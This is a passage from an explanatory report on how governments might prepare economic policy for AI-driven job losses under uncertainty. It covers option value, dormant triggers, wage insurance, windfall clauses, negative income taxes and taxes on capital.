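In the example, the option value is 80 − 60 = 20, so building at once makes sense only if the extra benefits in the meantime exceed that. The option value is never negative, and it does not depend on anyone disliking risk.

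Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and will make one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $100.

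If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, in which case the factory would earn a profit of $650. If the price falls, the firm loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of $650, discounted by one year, or about $295. The firm should wait, even though building now is profitable on average.

Fisher shows that the two calculations have the same mathematical form, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more finely. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning if people preserve the land, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the net value of preserving it when people expect to learn.

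Both depend on learning something in time to act on it. The OECD therefore lists the opportunity to learn, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for this kind of option value. A government that waits for better evidence about AI gains nothing if the evidence arrives too late to use. In the decision rule, s is the chance that the evidence arrives too late.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

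In the valley and factory examples, acting is irreversible and waiting keeps the options open, but sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studies pollution, where doing nothing can cause permanent damage. A government that controls pollution and later learns that the lake was safe can allow pollution again, but if it waits, it may be unable to bring the lake back.

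Even after the water is clean again, the trout may not return, because another species has taken their place. Similarly, jobs came back after the China shock, but mostly for people other than those who had lost them. Fisher and Hanemann also considered cases where nobody knows in advance which period is the last in which action will work.

Preparing for AI involves both kinds of irreversibility. A government cannot recover money spent on a programme it never needs, which favours waiting. But it also cannot fully reverse the damage to people's careers if it acts too late, which favours starting early.

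Climate economists have studied the same conflict for decades. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, but power stations and other equipment for cutting emissions are also long-lived investments. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a "bad news principle" for the lasting effect of emissions. A government can relax its limits if warming proves less harmful than expected, but it cannot take back past emissions if warming proves worse. The possibility of bad news therefore justifies stricter limits today.

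The opposite reasoning applies to investment. If warming proves less harmful than expected, companies will regret buying equipment that they cannot sell or use for anything else, and that possibility justifies spending less today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects.

Economists built models to find out which effect is larger, and the answers depended on their assumptions. Charles Kolstad added learning to a well-known climate model in 1996 and found that only the irreversibility of investment mattered. Temperatures rose so slowly in the model that governments could always make slightly deeper emissions cuts later. Two other economists reached a similar result in 2003, as did Pindyck with his models.

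None of these models allowed for a sudden catastrophe. Including one could justify earlier and stricter action, but only if emissions strongly affected the chance of the catastrophe. Harry Clarke and William Reed showed this in 1994 with a model in which disaster strikes at a random time. In their model, people should pollute less if pollution steeply raises the odds of disaster, but more if it has no effect on the odds, because restraint then cannot protect them.

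Pindyck concluded in 2006 that research had not settled whether to take strict action immediately or go slowly and learn more first. Some later models support early action. In a model by Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, the carbon price starts high and falls as people learn more about the damage, and delay is very costly. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, also found that the risk of severe long-term damage justifies strict near-term cuts in emissions.

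Climate economics therefore gives no general reason to act early or to wait. Kolstad's case for waiting rests on slow warming, which leaves time to adjust. It would apply to AI if job losses built up slowly and visibly, but not if they came suddenly during a recession. Clarke and Reed's result illustrates that a large danger justifies a policy only if the policy reduces the chance of harm or the resulting damage. Economic preparation would have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, so its value depends on how much it reduces the losses afterwards.

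The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) recommends ordering decisions so that early steps preserve options and later ones can use what people have learned. This advice applies to AI as well as climate change. For example, a government could build a system for paying people before it decides whom to pay and how much.

### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

The decision rule seems open to abuse, because anyone could justify almost any spending by imagining a large enough disaster. Suppose someone puts the chance of an economic catastrophe at one in a million and says that a programme would avert a loss ten million times its cost. With s = 0.5, the left side of the rule is 5 and the right side is almost exactly 1, so the programme passes.

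One safeguard is to limit B to the losses the programme could prevent. Suppose a benefits system costs $1 billion to prepare, and ten million people would each lose $100,000 without it. If it prevented all of that loss, it would save $1 trillion, 1,000 times its cost. At s = 0.5, it would still fail the test if the chance of large effects were below about 0.2 per cent.

Another problem is that nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion for an event that has never happened, although the difference changes the expected loss a thousandfold. The same reasoning would also support spending on every other imaginable disaster, which no government could afford. Governments therefore have to compare AI with pandemics, wars and ordinary recessions, and favour measures that would help with several of them.

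The case for preparing for AI does not depend on such tiny probabilities. Even if the 10 per cent chance derived from Jack Clark's forecast is several times too high, it rests on estimates that people can dispute with evidence, unlike a chance of one in a million.

B is the weaker number. Pindyck noted that climate models with catastrophes more or less assumed the size of the disaster instead of inferring it from evidence. B = 50 has the same weakness, so a careful planner would try much smaller values. With a 10 per cent chance of large effects and s = 0.5, the programme fails if B is 15 and passes if B is 20.

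### Leaving the problem to a richer future

Another proposal is to wait, because AI itself may make the problem easier to solve. If AI makes the economy much richer, a future government could use a small share of the gains to compensate people who lose out. It might also have AI advisers that could design better policies than people can today.

Economists give less weight to future losses, partly because people will probably be richer when they occur. Pindyck reports that the American budget office has suggested discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, a loss ten years away counts for about half as much as one today. In the example with a 10 per cent chance, this lowers the left side of the rule from 2.5 to about 1.3, which is still above the right side.

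The argument from wealth is stronger if growth is explosive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote under the direction of an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models an economy in which output suddenly grows tenfold but ordinary households' share of consumption falls to a twentieth of what it was. Their consumption therefore halves.

The government then takes 30 per cent of the AI owners' consumption, and more than a quarter of the money is wasted, but households still end up with 3.5 times their original consumption. In a milder case, output grows by half and households' share halves, so they lose a quarter of their consumption. By the paper's formula, the same wasteful tax would bring them only slightly above their original level. Extreme growth can therefore make up for badly designed policy much more easily than moderate growth can.

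The model also assumes that the government can collect the tax and pay the money out immediately. A benefits office may lack the records it needs to make the payments, and owners who control most of the economy may resist the tax. Someone who loses a home in the first year of a transition gets little help from abundance five years later. Chen concludes that transfers triggered by such an event may be worth designing in advance.

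MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it often makes sense to leave problems to later AI systems. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, researchers gain little by searching for new drugs by hand today. The same may be true of some detailed policy design, such as calculating the best tax rate for an industry that does not exist yet.

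MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write for the research organisation Forethought, list several conditions under which waiting for better AI does not work. One is that a problem may arrive before AI is good enough to solve it. For instance, AI that can replace many office workers might come years before AI that governments trust to redesign the tax system.

Some chances to act also disappear early. Countries are now setting rules on autonomous weapons that may influence how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and note that the last significant one has been in force for nearly sixty years with little change. In economic policy, the first rules on who owns AI systems and how governments tax their profits could also be hard to replace, because companies will invest expecting those rules to last.

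Time lags are the most relevant condition for jobs and benefits. An AI system might draft an excellent insurance law in an hour, but elected politicians would still have to agree on it. In the 1930s, the American plan for unemployment insurance took months to draft, while the argument over whether to have one took years. Better advice might shorten such arguments, if politicians were willing to listen.

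A government that plans to rely on AI advice later also has to make sure its officials can use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who work on sensitive subjects often cannot use the best AI models because of security and purchasing rules. The government therefore has to change those rules, train staff and learn which systems it can trust before it needs the advice.

### Agreements made before the winners are known

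Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain. For example, people can buy insurance against a fire only before it happens. Philosophers call not knowing one's own future position a "veil of ignorance."

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Moorhouse, 2026) gives an example with two great powers, such as the United States and China. Each has an even chance of using AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep one. If they agreed in advance to share equally, each would be sure of 5,000.

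Moorhouse assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to a country. Going from 1 unit to 100 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. This means a 50/50 gamble between 1 and 10,000 is only as good as a guaranteed 100. The agreement gives each side 5,000, which is fifty times as much.

As one side becomes more confident of winning, it has less reason to share. In this example, an equal split appeals to both sides only while each has between about an 8 and 92 per cent chance of winning. Outside that range, the likely winner would demand a larger share, and a side that is certain to win has no selfish reason to share anything.

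Citizens of one country could make a similar bargain by supporting insurance for whoever loses work to AI. But some can already guess how they would fare. An electrician who believes the extreme scenario for 2030 expects higher wages, and so has less reason to pay for insurance than an office worker. This bargain may therefore become harder to reach well before any large job losses.

Companies could make commitments too. In the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an AI company would promise to donate part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. It would make this promise long before it had any serious prospect of such profits. The money could pay for retraining or support people who could no longer find work, including people in countries that could not tax the company.

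The donation would work like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year).

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that promises to donate some of its future profits and then earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about $488 billion a year. But in 2019, if the company had a 1 per cent chance of such profits and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost of all its future donations would have been only about $650 million in 2010 dollars.

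O'Keefe and colleagues compare this expected cost with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in the same dollars. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the clause's figure covers every future year. But the expected cost rises with the chance of success, and at a 10 per cent chance it would be about $6.5 billion.

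An early promise may also be easier to defend in court. American company directors have to act in the company's interests, and judges assess their decisions by what they knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options later yielded more than $5.3 billion, far more than the whole company had been worth earlier in 2005, but they were a reasonable payment when the company granted them.

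A tax could achieve the same aim, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall. They favour the clause partly because it needs only the consent of individual firms, whereas a tax needs a political majority. But they worry that a firm could avoid its promise through accounting tricks or simply break it. Enforcement would be hardest in the case the clause is meant for, when one firm has become extraordinarily rich and powerful.

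Moorhouse sees similar difficulties. No higher authority can force a great power to keep its word, although AI might make it easier to check whether each side is complying. Courts in most common-law countries generally will not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not yet exist.

People may also give away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Many people, struggling with very high inflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, which made a few insiders very rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit and letting courts cancel agreements that were clearly unwise from the start. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes similar safeguards but maintains that deals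 made under shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

### Bargaining power and legitimacy

Workers can demand a share of the gains from AI partly because employers need them. If a strike costs a firm $10 million a day, the firm has good reason to negotiate. If AI can do 80 per cent of the work and the rest can wait, the strike costs only $2 million a day and the workers have much less bargaining power. This is a reason to settle how the gains will be shared while labour is still valuable.

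MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers would lose most of their influence over AI companies once AI could do the research. Researchers now influence these companies by choosing which ones to work for, and they could refuse as a group to work for a company that crossed certain lines. If recursive self-improvement comes before wider automation, they would lose their bargaining power before most other workers.

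Not everyone would necessarily lose power. If the 20 per cent of the work that AI cannot do is essential, the remaining workers could still stop the whole firm by striking, and they might gain power. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes, so in a democracy ten million of them, if angry, could have more influence than they did as contented employees.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Free Systems, questions whether early bargains can last at all. It argues that major American social contracts came out of political conflict. Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from popular movements that wanted something more radical. The public has not yet decided what it wants from AI, so the essay argues that proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for wealth funds and new taxes amount to a "settlement offer" before negotiations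 have begun.

People who later lose their jobs might see such a bargain as a way for AI companies to protect themselves, and demand much more. They would have no particular reason to respect terms they had no part in negotiating. The essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, though it calls that number arbitrary.

This objection is strong against private offers from AI companies, including the Windfall Clause if its supporters present it as a complete settlement. It is weaker against laws that an elected legislature passes after public debate. Even a law may lapse, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

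The essay also cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's view that lasting, inclusive institutions emerge when groups with real power bargain with each other. This supports waiting if the people AI harms will gain power as they organise, but acting early if they will lose power as employers stop needing them. History offers little guidance, because past labour movements made their demands while industry still depended on their members' work.

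## Which measures can be prepared under uncertainty

Some preparations are cheap to start and easy to change, while others commit a government to large payments for decades. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts measures by purpose, into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Sorting them by the size of the commitment makes it easier to see what a government would lose by guessing wrong about AI.

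Better measurement requires only surveys and staff. Delivery capacity consists of the records, software and trained people needed to pay the right amount to the right person. Legislators pass dormant rules in advance, and the rules take effect only if a trigger is met. Permanent programmes start paying or taxing people at once and continue until a later government ends them.

The table compares the four. Its entries are rough judgements, based partly on how long similar projects took in the past.

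| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Reversibility | Value if recursive self-improvement never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement | Low | Months to a year or two | Easy to change or stop | Better data on any change in the labour market |
| Delivery capacity | Moderate, plus upkeep | 6 to 8 months for an upgrade, 18 to 21 for a major system | The money is gone, but other programmes can use the system | Faster payments and less fraud in ordinary recessions |
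| Dormant rules | Very low until triggered, then possibly billions of dollars | Unpredictable time to pass a law, then weeks or months | Easy to repeal before anyone receives money | High for jobless benefits, low for taxes aimed only at AI |
| Permanent programmes | Billions to trillions of dollars a year | Often several years | Hard once people rely on them | Varies widely |

Measurement and delivery capacity are the easiest to justify, because a government would want both even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Anthropic suggests that agencies track how intensively people use AI and how productive workers are at firms that have adopted it. It also proposes requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models.

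Anthropic's proposed government unit would interpret the data and test how well institutions could cope with a shock. It could, for example, ask each state what would happen if benefit claims tripled in a month, and find the weak systems before a real surge. Many countries are less prepared, since only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic groups its other proposals into three tiers by unemployment rate. News reports describe the tiers as approximately 5 per cent, approximately 10 per cent and "unprecedented" unemployment. The framework gives no figure for the third tier, describing it as unemployment "exceeding historical peaks".

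| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund |

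American unemployment exceeded 14 per cent in every year from 1931 to 1940, so the third tier would start well above that. Unemployment reaches only 11.9 per cent in the extreme scenario for 2030, which Anthropic's institute helped to produce. Labour's share of income falls from about 60 to 45 per cent in that scenario, but a government that followed the tiers literally would still be in the second and would not yet have turned to new taxes on capital. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and labour's share of income, but does not say what levels should prompt action.

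Anthropic bases its recommendations on AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they are not a plan for recursive self-improvement, although the third tier comes close. The company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that tier and lists only candidate policies to study.

The evidence for the smaller measures is mixed. Anthropic notes that wage insurance has worked well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany. Systems that recommend vacancies to jobseekers have only modest effects. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis, but can also support unproductive firms and attract fraud.

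The capital accounts would give people investments, and Anthropic wants to start them before any disruption is visible because the investments need time to grow. At 6 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,190 after three years and about $10,300 after forty. The accounts could matter a great deal to today's children, but they would barely help someone who loses a job in 2030.

Anthropic has an interest in several of these proposals. It wants the accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, to be allowed to hold stakes in AI companies. That would spread the gains from AI, but it could also increase demand for Anthropic's own shares, which the company is preparing to sell to the public. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, and has so far committed $200 million to research on them and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

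### How a trigger works

A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, a response and a rule for stopping. Suppose a law gives unemployed people 26 weeks of benefits in normal times. It adds 13 weeks when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 5.5 per cent, and another 13 when it reaches 6.5 per cent. Each extension ends when the average falls half a percentage point below its threshold, so that small movements do not keep switching it on and off.

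If unemployment is 4.6 per cent in January and 4.9 per cent in February and then keeps rising, the rule works as follows.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Extra weeks, from the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0 |
| April | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0 |
| May | 6.3% | 5.8% | 13 |
| June | 6.8% | 6.3% | 13 |
| July | 7.1% | 6.7% | 26 |

Unemployment passes 5.5 per cent in April, but the extension starts in June. One month of the delay comes from averaging and the other from waiting for the figures. Someone whose benefits run out at the end of April would receive no benefits for May unless the law allowed back payments.

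At the average benefit of $378 a week in late 2019, 13 extra weeks would cost about $4,900 per person, or $4.9 billion for every million people who used them all.

The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1970, when it created the Extended Benefits programme. Anthropic says that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly across the states, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. It suggests making extensions automatic and uniform. This modest reform would help in any recession.

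### How triggers fail

A trigger can depend on the wrong indicator. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment. In that case, a trigger tied to the unemployment rate may never reach its threshold. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

Adding a second indicator reduces this risk. For example, a law could start aid when either unemployment or a measure of falling wages crosses its threshold. But each additional indicator could also trigger aid by mistake.

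Late or noisy data cause a different problem. Suppose the threshold for activating a measure is 5.5 per cent unemployment, and the monthly rate goes from 5.2 to 5.6 per cent and back to 5.2. A rule based on a single month would activate the measure, while one based on the three-month average of 5.3 would not. Averaging over a longer period would prevent more false alarms but delay help in a real crisis.

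The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If an ordinary recession triggers longer unemployment benefits, the money still goes to people without work. A false alarm would do more harm if it started a new tax or permanently changed who owns companies.

*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a trigger of that more demanding kind. An index of job disruption would activate a tax on corporate equity, extending an idea Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in 2021. Investors might sell shares as the index approached its threshold, and companies would have a strong reason to dispute how officials calculated the index.

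Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government could start buying shares when capital's share of national income passes a set level. But investors try to anticipate profits, so share prices would probably have risen by then, and the public would pay more and miss much of the gain. Triggers like this therefore work better for benefits, which people need only after they lose income, than for investments, which have to be made before the gains.

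Legislators can also repeal a trigger. This is easiest before anyone receives money from it, but they may be most tempted to do so when it activates and its cost appears in the budget. A trigger is more likely to survive if many voters understand it and expect to benefit from it.

National averages can miss concentrated losses. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted policies that can change over time, because AI will affect some workers much more than others. A trigger could use data on a single occupation, such as clerical work. But figures for small groups vary more from month to month, and officials would have to decide who belongs to the occupation.

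### Responding to AI progress and to job losses

A government could also base its triggers on what AI systems can do, which would give it more time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises against this for economic policy. AI models mostly wrote the report's drafts, which researchers at the research organisation RAND directed and checked.

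Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to the evidence it needs. A model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security policy should respond to capabilities. Policies on jobs and training can wait for observed effects, such as layoffs and falling wages, because a model that could do an accountant's work does not put any accountants out of work until firms use it.

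Sarma and colleagues make one large exception for the means of responding, which must exist beforehand. Money in the budget, training capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration, so waiting for job losses before building these "shock absorbers" would leave workers unprotected when they most need help. Sarma and colleagues also accept that AI could displace people so suddenly that retraining and new jobs would not be enough.

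They are wary of "trip wires" that would start a policy automatically when AI reaches some milestone. AI models have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that the tests' designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Experts also disagree about what each milestone means.

Milestones can still prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues give the example of AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which should make planners reconsider any assumption that change is far off. A government might respond by testing its payment systems and checking that its dormant laws are up to date, but it would start paying people only when jobs or wages began to fall.

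### Insuring jobs and wages

Unemployment insurance is the obvious place to start, because it already exists and can expand quickly. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that widespread job losses would require other responses too. People whose whole occupation is shrinking may need more than six months to find work, especially if they have to learn new skills first. Many young people who have never had a steady job do not qualify.

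Longer or larger benefits would help with the first problem, but economists have long worried that such benefits discourage people from looking for work. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder when their benefits are about to end. Anthropic cites research showing that extended benefits did little to discourage searching in the Great Recession and the pandemic. Both findings can be true, because searching harder achieves less when there are few jobs. This supports extending benefits when unemployment is high and ending the extension when unemployment falls, as a trigger does.

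In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that trade unions run a reformed system of benefits and retraining. Workers would deal with a union when they needed help, which could strengthen unions as well as the safety net. This system would take longer to set up than simply extending benefits, and employers who oppose unions would probably resist it.

Unemployment insurance also stops when someone takes a new job, even one that pays much less. The economist Robert Litan proposes a new form of insurance to fill gaps like this. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out how it could protect workers from disruption caused by AI and what it would cost.

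The cost of any such insurance depends mainly on how many people claim and how far their pay falls. Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, offered older workers wage insurance that covered half of the fall in their pay for two years. On the same terms, if a million people a year moved to jobs paying $10,000 less, two million would be receiving $5,000 a year each at any time, which would cost $10 billion a year. If 20 million people were receiving payments and each had lost $20,000 in annual pay, the cost would be $200 billion a year.

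Dynan and colleagues also note that two people doing the same job for the same pay could receive different amounts because one of them used to earn more. They add that opening the insurance to everyone would spare officials from deciding which layoffs AI had caused, but would cost more. One compromise is to cover people who lose jobs in mass layoffs or in shrinking occupations, whatever the cause.

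Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, reject this approach. They argue that earlier programmes did little for workers who had to change jobs and raised costs for everyone else. Wage insurance and training linked to particular employers have a better record than that, but they have a point about many general training schemes. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the rich-country average on training and employment services, so a large expansion would go well beyond what the country has tried recently.

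Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance on a small scale. If AI caused large job losses, the government could expand it faster than it could create a new programme. If not, the programme would still help people displaced by trade or other technologies. They have not estimated the cost but think it might not be large.

### Google DeepMind's negative income tax

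The Google DeepMind essay *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies on whether each would give people more control over their lives, protect their welfare, work in different scenarios, and be feasible to introduce. A policy can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would still work if most jobs disappeared, but its cost makes it hard to introduce.

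*Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated method with several software agents to score 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Suppose waiting costs nothing if AI has mild effects and 40 if it has severe ones. A small programme that can grow costs 2 in the mild case and 14 in the severe case, and a large programme costs 10 in either case. The greatest possible regret is 30 for waiting, 10 for the large programme and 4 for the small one, so the small programme is the safest choice.

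This method does not need probabilities, so it is useful when nobody agrees on them. But it gives a very unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one, so the choice of scenarios can determine the result. Scores from software agents help organise judgements, but they are much weaker evidence than a trial with real people.

Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. If G is the payment to someone with no income, and the payment shrinks by a share t of whatever they earn, then

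payment = G − t × income

With G = $12,000 and t = 0.5, someone who earns nothing receives $12,000. Someone who earns $16,000 receives $4,000 and has $20,000 in total. Payments stop at an income of $24,000, and people always gain by earning more.

This design avoids some of the problems with triggers. The payment depends on each person's income, so it rises when someone's pay falls, even if national unemployment is low. A graduate who never finds a first job can also qualify.

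A negative income tax is much cheaper than a universal basic income, which pays everyone the full amount. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Part of the difference is accounting, because a government could tax a universal payment back from people with high incomes. But even a negative income tax would be a large permanent programme, and it would cost money from the start because many people already have low incomes.

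The tax also requires up-to-date information about earnings, which Britain's payroll records provide much better than the American system does. A government could improve its payroll records now and decide later whether to introduce the tax.

Google DeepMind's parent company sells AI. A scheme funded by general taxation would spread the cost of displacement across all taxpayers, while a special tax on AI would put more of it on companies like Google. This is a reason to check how any version of the plan would raise the money, though it does not make the recommendation wrong.

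### What faster growth would do for public finances

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI could change the American budget over the next thirty years. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP over that period. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt is then 39 percentage points lower than projected, but still well above today's level.

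Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario has twice as much extra growth, but all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt falls by only 49 points, because the government taxes capital income lightly. They assume a rate of about 15 per cent on the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth of households. Taxing the gains at that higher rate would reduce debt by 94 points. The tax system therefore strongly affects whether a government can afford to help displaced workers.

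Part of the improvement may also be illusory, because it comes mostly from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and past governments have usually let much of their spending keep pace. The scenarios give little guidance on the cost of a sudden shock, since even in the most disruptive one, unemployment rises by only two percentage points over three decades.

### Measures that still work if most wages fall

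Unemployment insurance and wage insurance both assume that most people can return to reasonably paid work. If most wages fell permanently, benefits based on old wages would become harder to justify, and taxes on pay would bring in less money just as more people needed help. Anthropic accepts that some measures from its first two tiers could then do harm by tying income more closely to employment. It suggests moving long-term benefits towards an equal basic amount for everyone.

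Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, examine which policies could still reduce inequality. They use a stricter definition of transformative AI than most writers do: machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, output (Y) requires physical capital (K), which includes computer chips and robots, and cognitive work (S), which people or AI can supply:

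Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

Here α sets the relative importance of the two inputs. Growiec and colleagues assume that θ is below zero, which makes the inputs complements, like the tasks in the model behind the 2030 scenarios. Adding more of one input therefore helps little when the other is scarce. For example, a thousand brilliant robot pilots are not much use with only one robot.

With α = 0.5 and θ = −1, one unit of each input produces an output of 1, and capital and cognitive work each earn half. If AI then increases cognitive work ninefold while capital stays the same, output rises to 1.8. Capital now earns 90 per cent of output and cognitive work earns 10 per cent, so the income from all cognitive work, by people and AI together, falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

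According to the paper, a tax on AI software would eventually do little to reduce inequality. One such tax is a token tax, a charge on the amount of text or other data that a model processes. In the paper's example, a 20 per cent tax on income from cognitive work would raise 2 per cent of output, even if AI did all the cognitive work. The same tax on capital income would raise 18 per cent of output.

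Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) take the opposite view in *Token Taxes*, arguing that a charge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale, could protect government revenue against the economic risks of advanced AI. The disagreement is partly about timing. Growiec and colleagues accept that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. Their long-run result also depends on software becoming cheap. If a few companies kept prices high, a token tax could remain useful for much longer.

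Two policies do best in the model. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on income from capital. The other is a universal basic income that the government funds from taxes on capital and increases as capital income grows. If the payment did not grow with capital income, it would soon become trivial compared with the rest of the economy.

An advantage of universal basic capital is that its payments grow automatically. A basic income depends on legislators continuing to raise it, and owners of capital would have good reason to lobby against increases. Dynan and colleagues add that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but want to pay their shareholders, so the public might collect more as a shareholder than as a tax collector. However, people must not be able to sell their claims, or ownership could soon become concentrated again, as it did with Russia's vouchers.

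Other taxes have more limited uses. A tax on consumption could work well while wages are falling, but it would miss much of the economy if AI systems used a large share of output to build more chips and robots. Land and other natural resources cannot be moved abroad to avoid tax, but they now account for less than 5 per cent of income. A government could also sell permits to build robots and chips, which would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits because companies would have to pay before building.

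Owners can avoid any tax on capital by moving it to another country. International agreement would help, and governments could base a company's contribution on its sales in their country. This matters most to countries without large AI companies of their own. If the profits go abroad, inequality among their citizens may fall, but only because the whole country is poorer.

Growiec and colleagues leave out many details of how markets and people behave, so their model can be used to rank policies but not to determine how large a tax or payment should be. The ranking also applies to an economy that may never exist. For now, a government can study both basic capital and basic income without choosing between them, keep better records of who owns companies, and perhaps start a small public investment fund.

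Dynan and colleagues consider such a fund reasonable insurance, even if the government borrows to buy the shares. If it borrowed $100 billion at 4 per cent and the shares returned 7 per cent on average, it would gain $3 billion a year. A 30 per cent fall in the market would cost it $30 billion. The risk is manageable while the fund is small, and the government would gain experience running it.

### What governments had enacted by December 2026

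The US federal government had taken one step towards wider ownership of capital by creating investment accounts for children, with an initial payment at birth. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to adults. The Census Bureau had also begun to collect more detailed information on how firms use AI.

Most of the larger ideas were still proposals in 2026. They included automatic and uniform benefit extensions, transition insurance, a negative income tax and a public fund to invest in AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the closest American model for transition insurance, had lapsed. No country had introduced a permanent universal basic income.

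Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to pass policies that would help workers today. An American who lost a job to AI in December 2026 would have had to rely mainly on ordinary unemployment insurance.

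## The case for waiting, and the replies to it

By December 2026 governments had enacted few of these measures, and some economists and computer scientists think they were right to wait. Their reasons include a belief that the danger is remote and distrust of the motives of the people who warn about it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil because it would be like working on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might have too many people one day, but perhaps not for hundreds of years, and nobody could do anything productive about it now.

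The reasoning is sound if the danger is that distant. If AI could not transform the economy before 2300, even a policy that took 26 years, as Norway's oil fund did, could wait until 2274.

But in the same interview Ng called the job market the bigger worry, because machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. A year later he repeated the comparison with Mars and predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng suggested a basic income or, if the United States was not ready for that, paying people to study.

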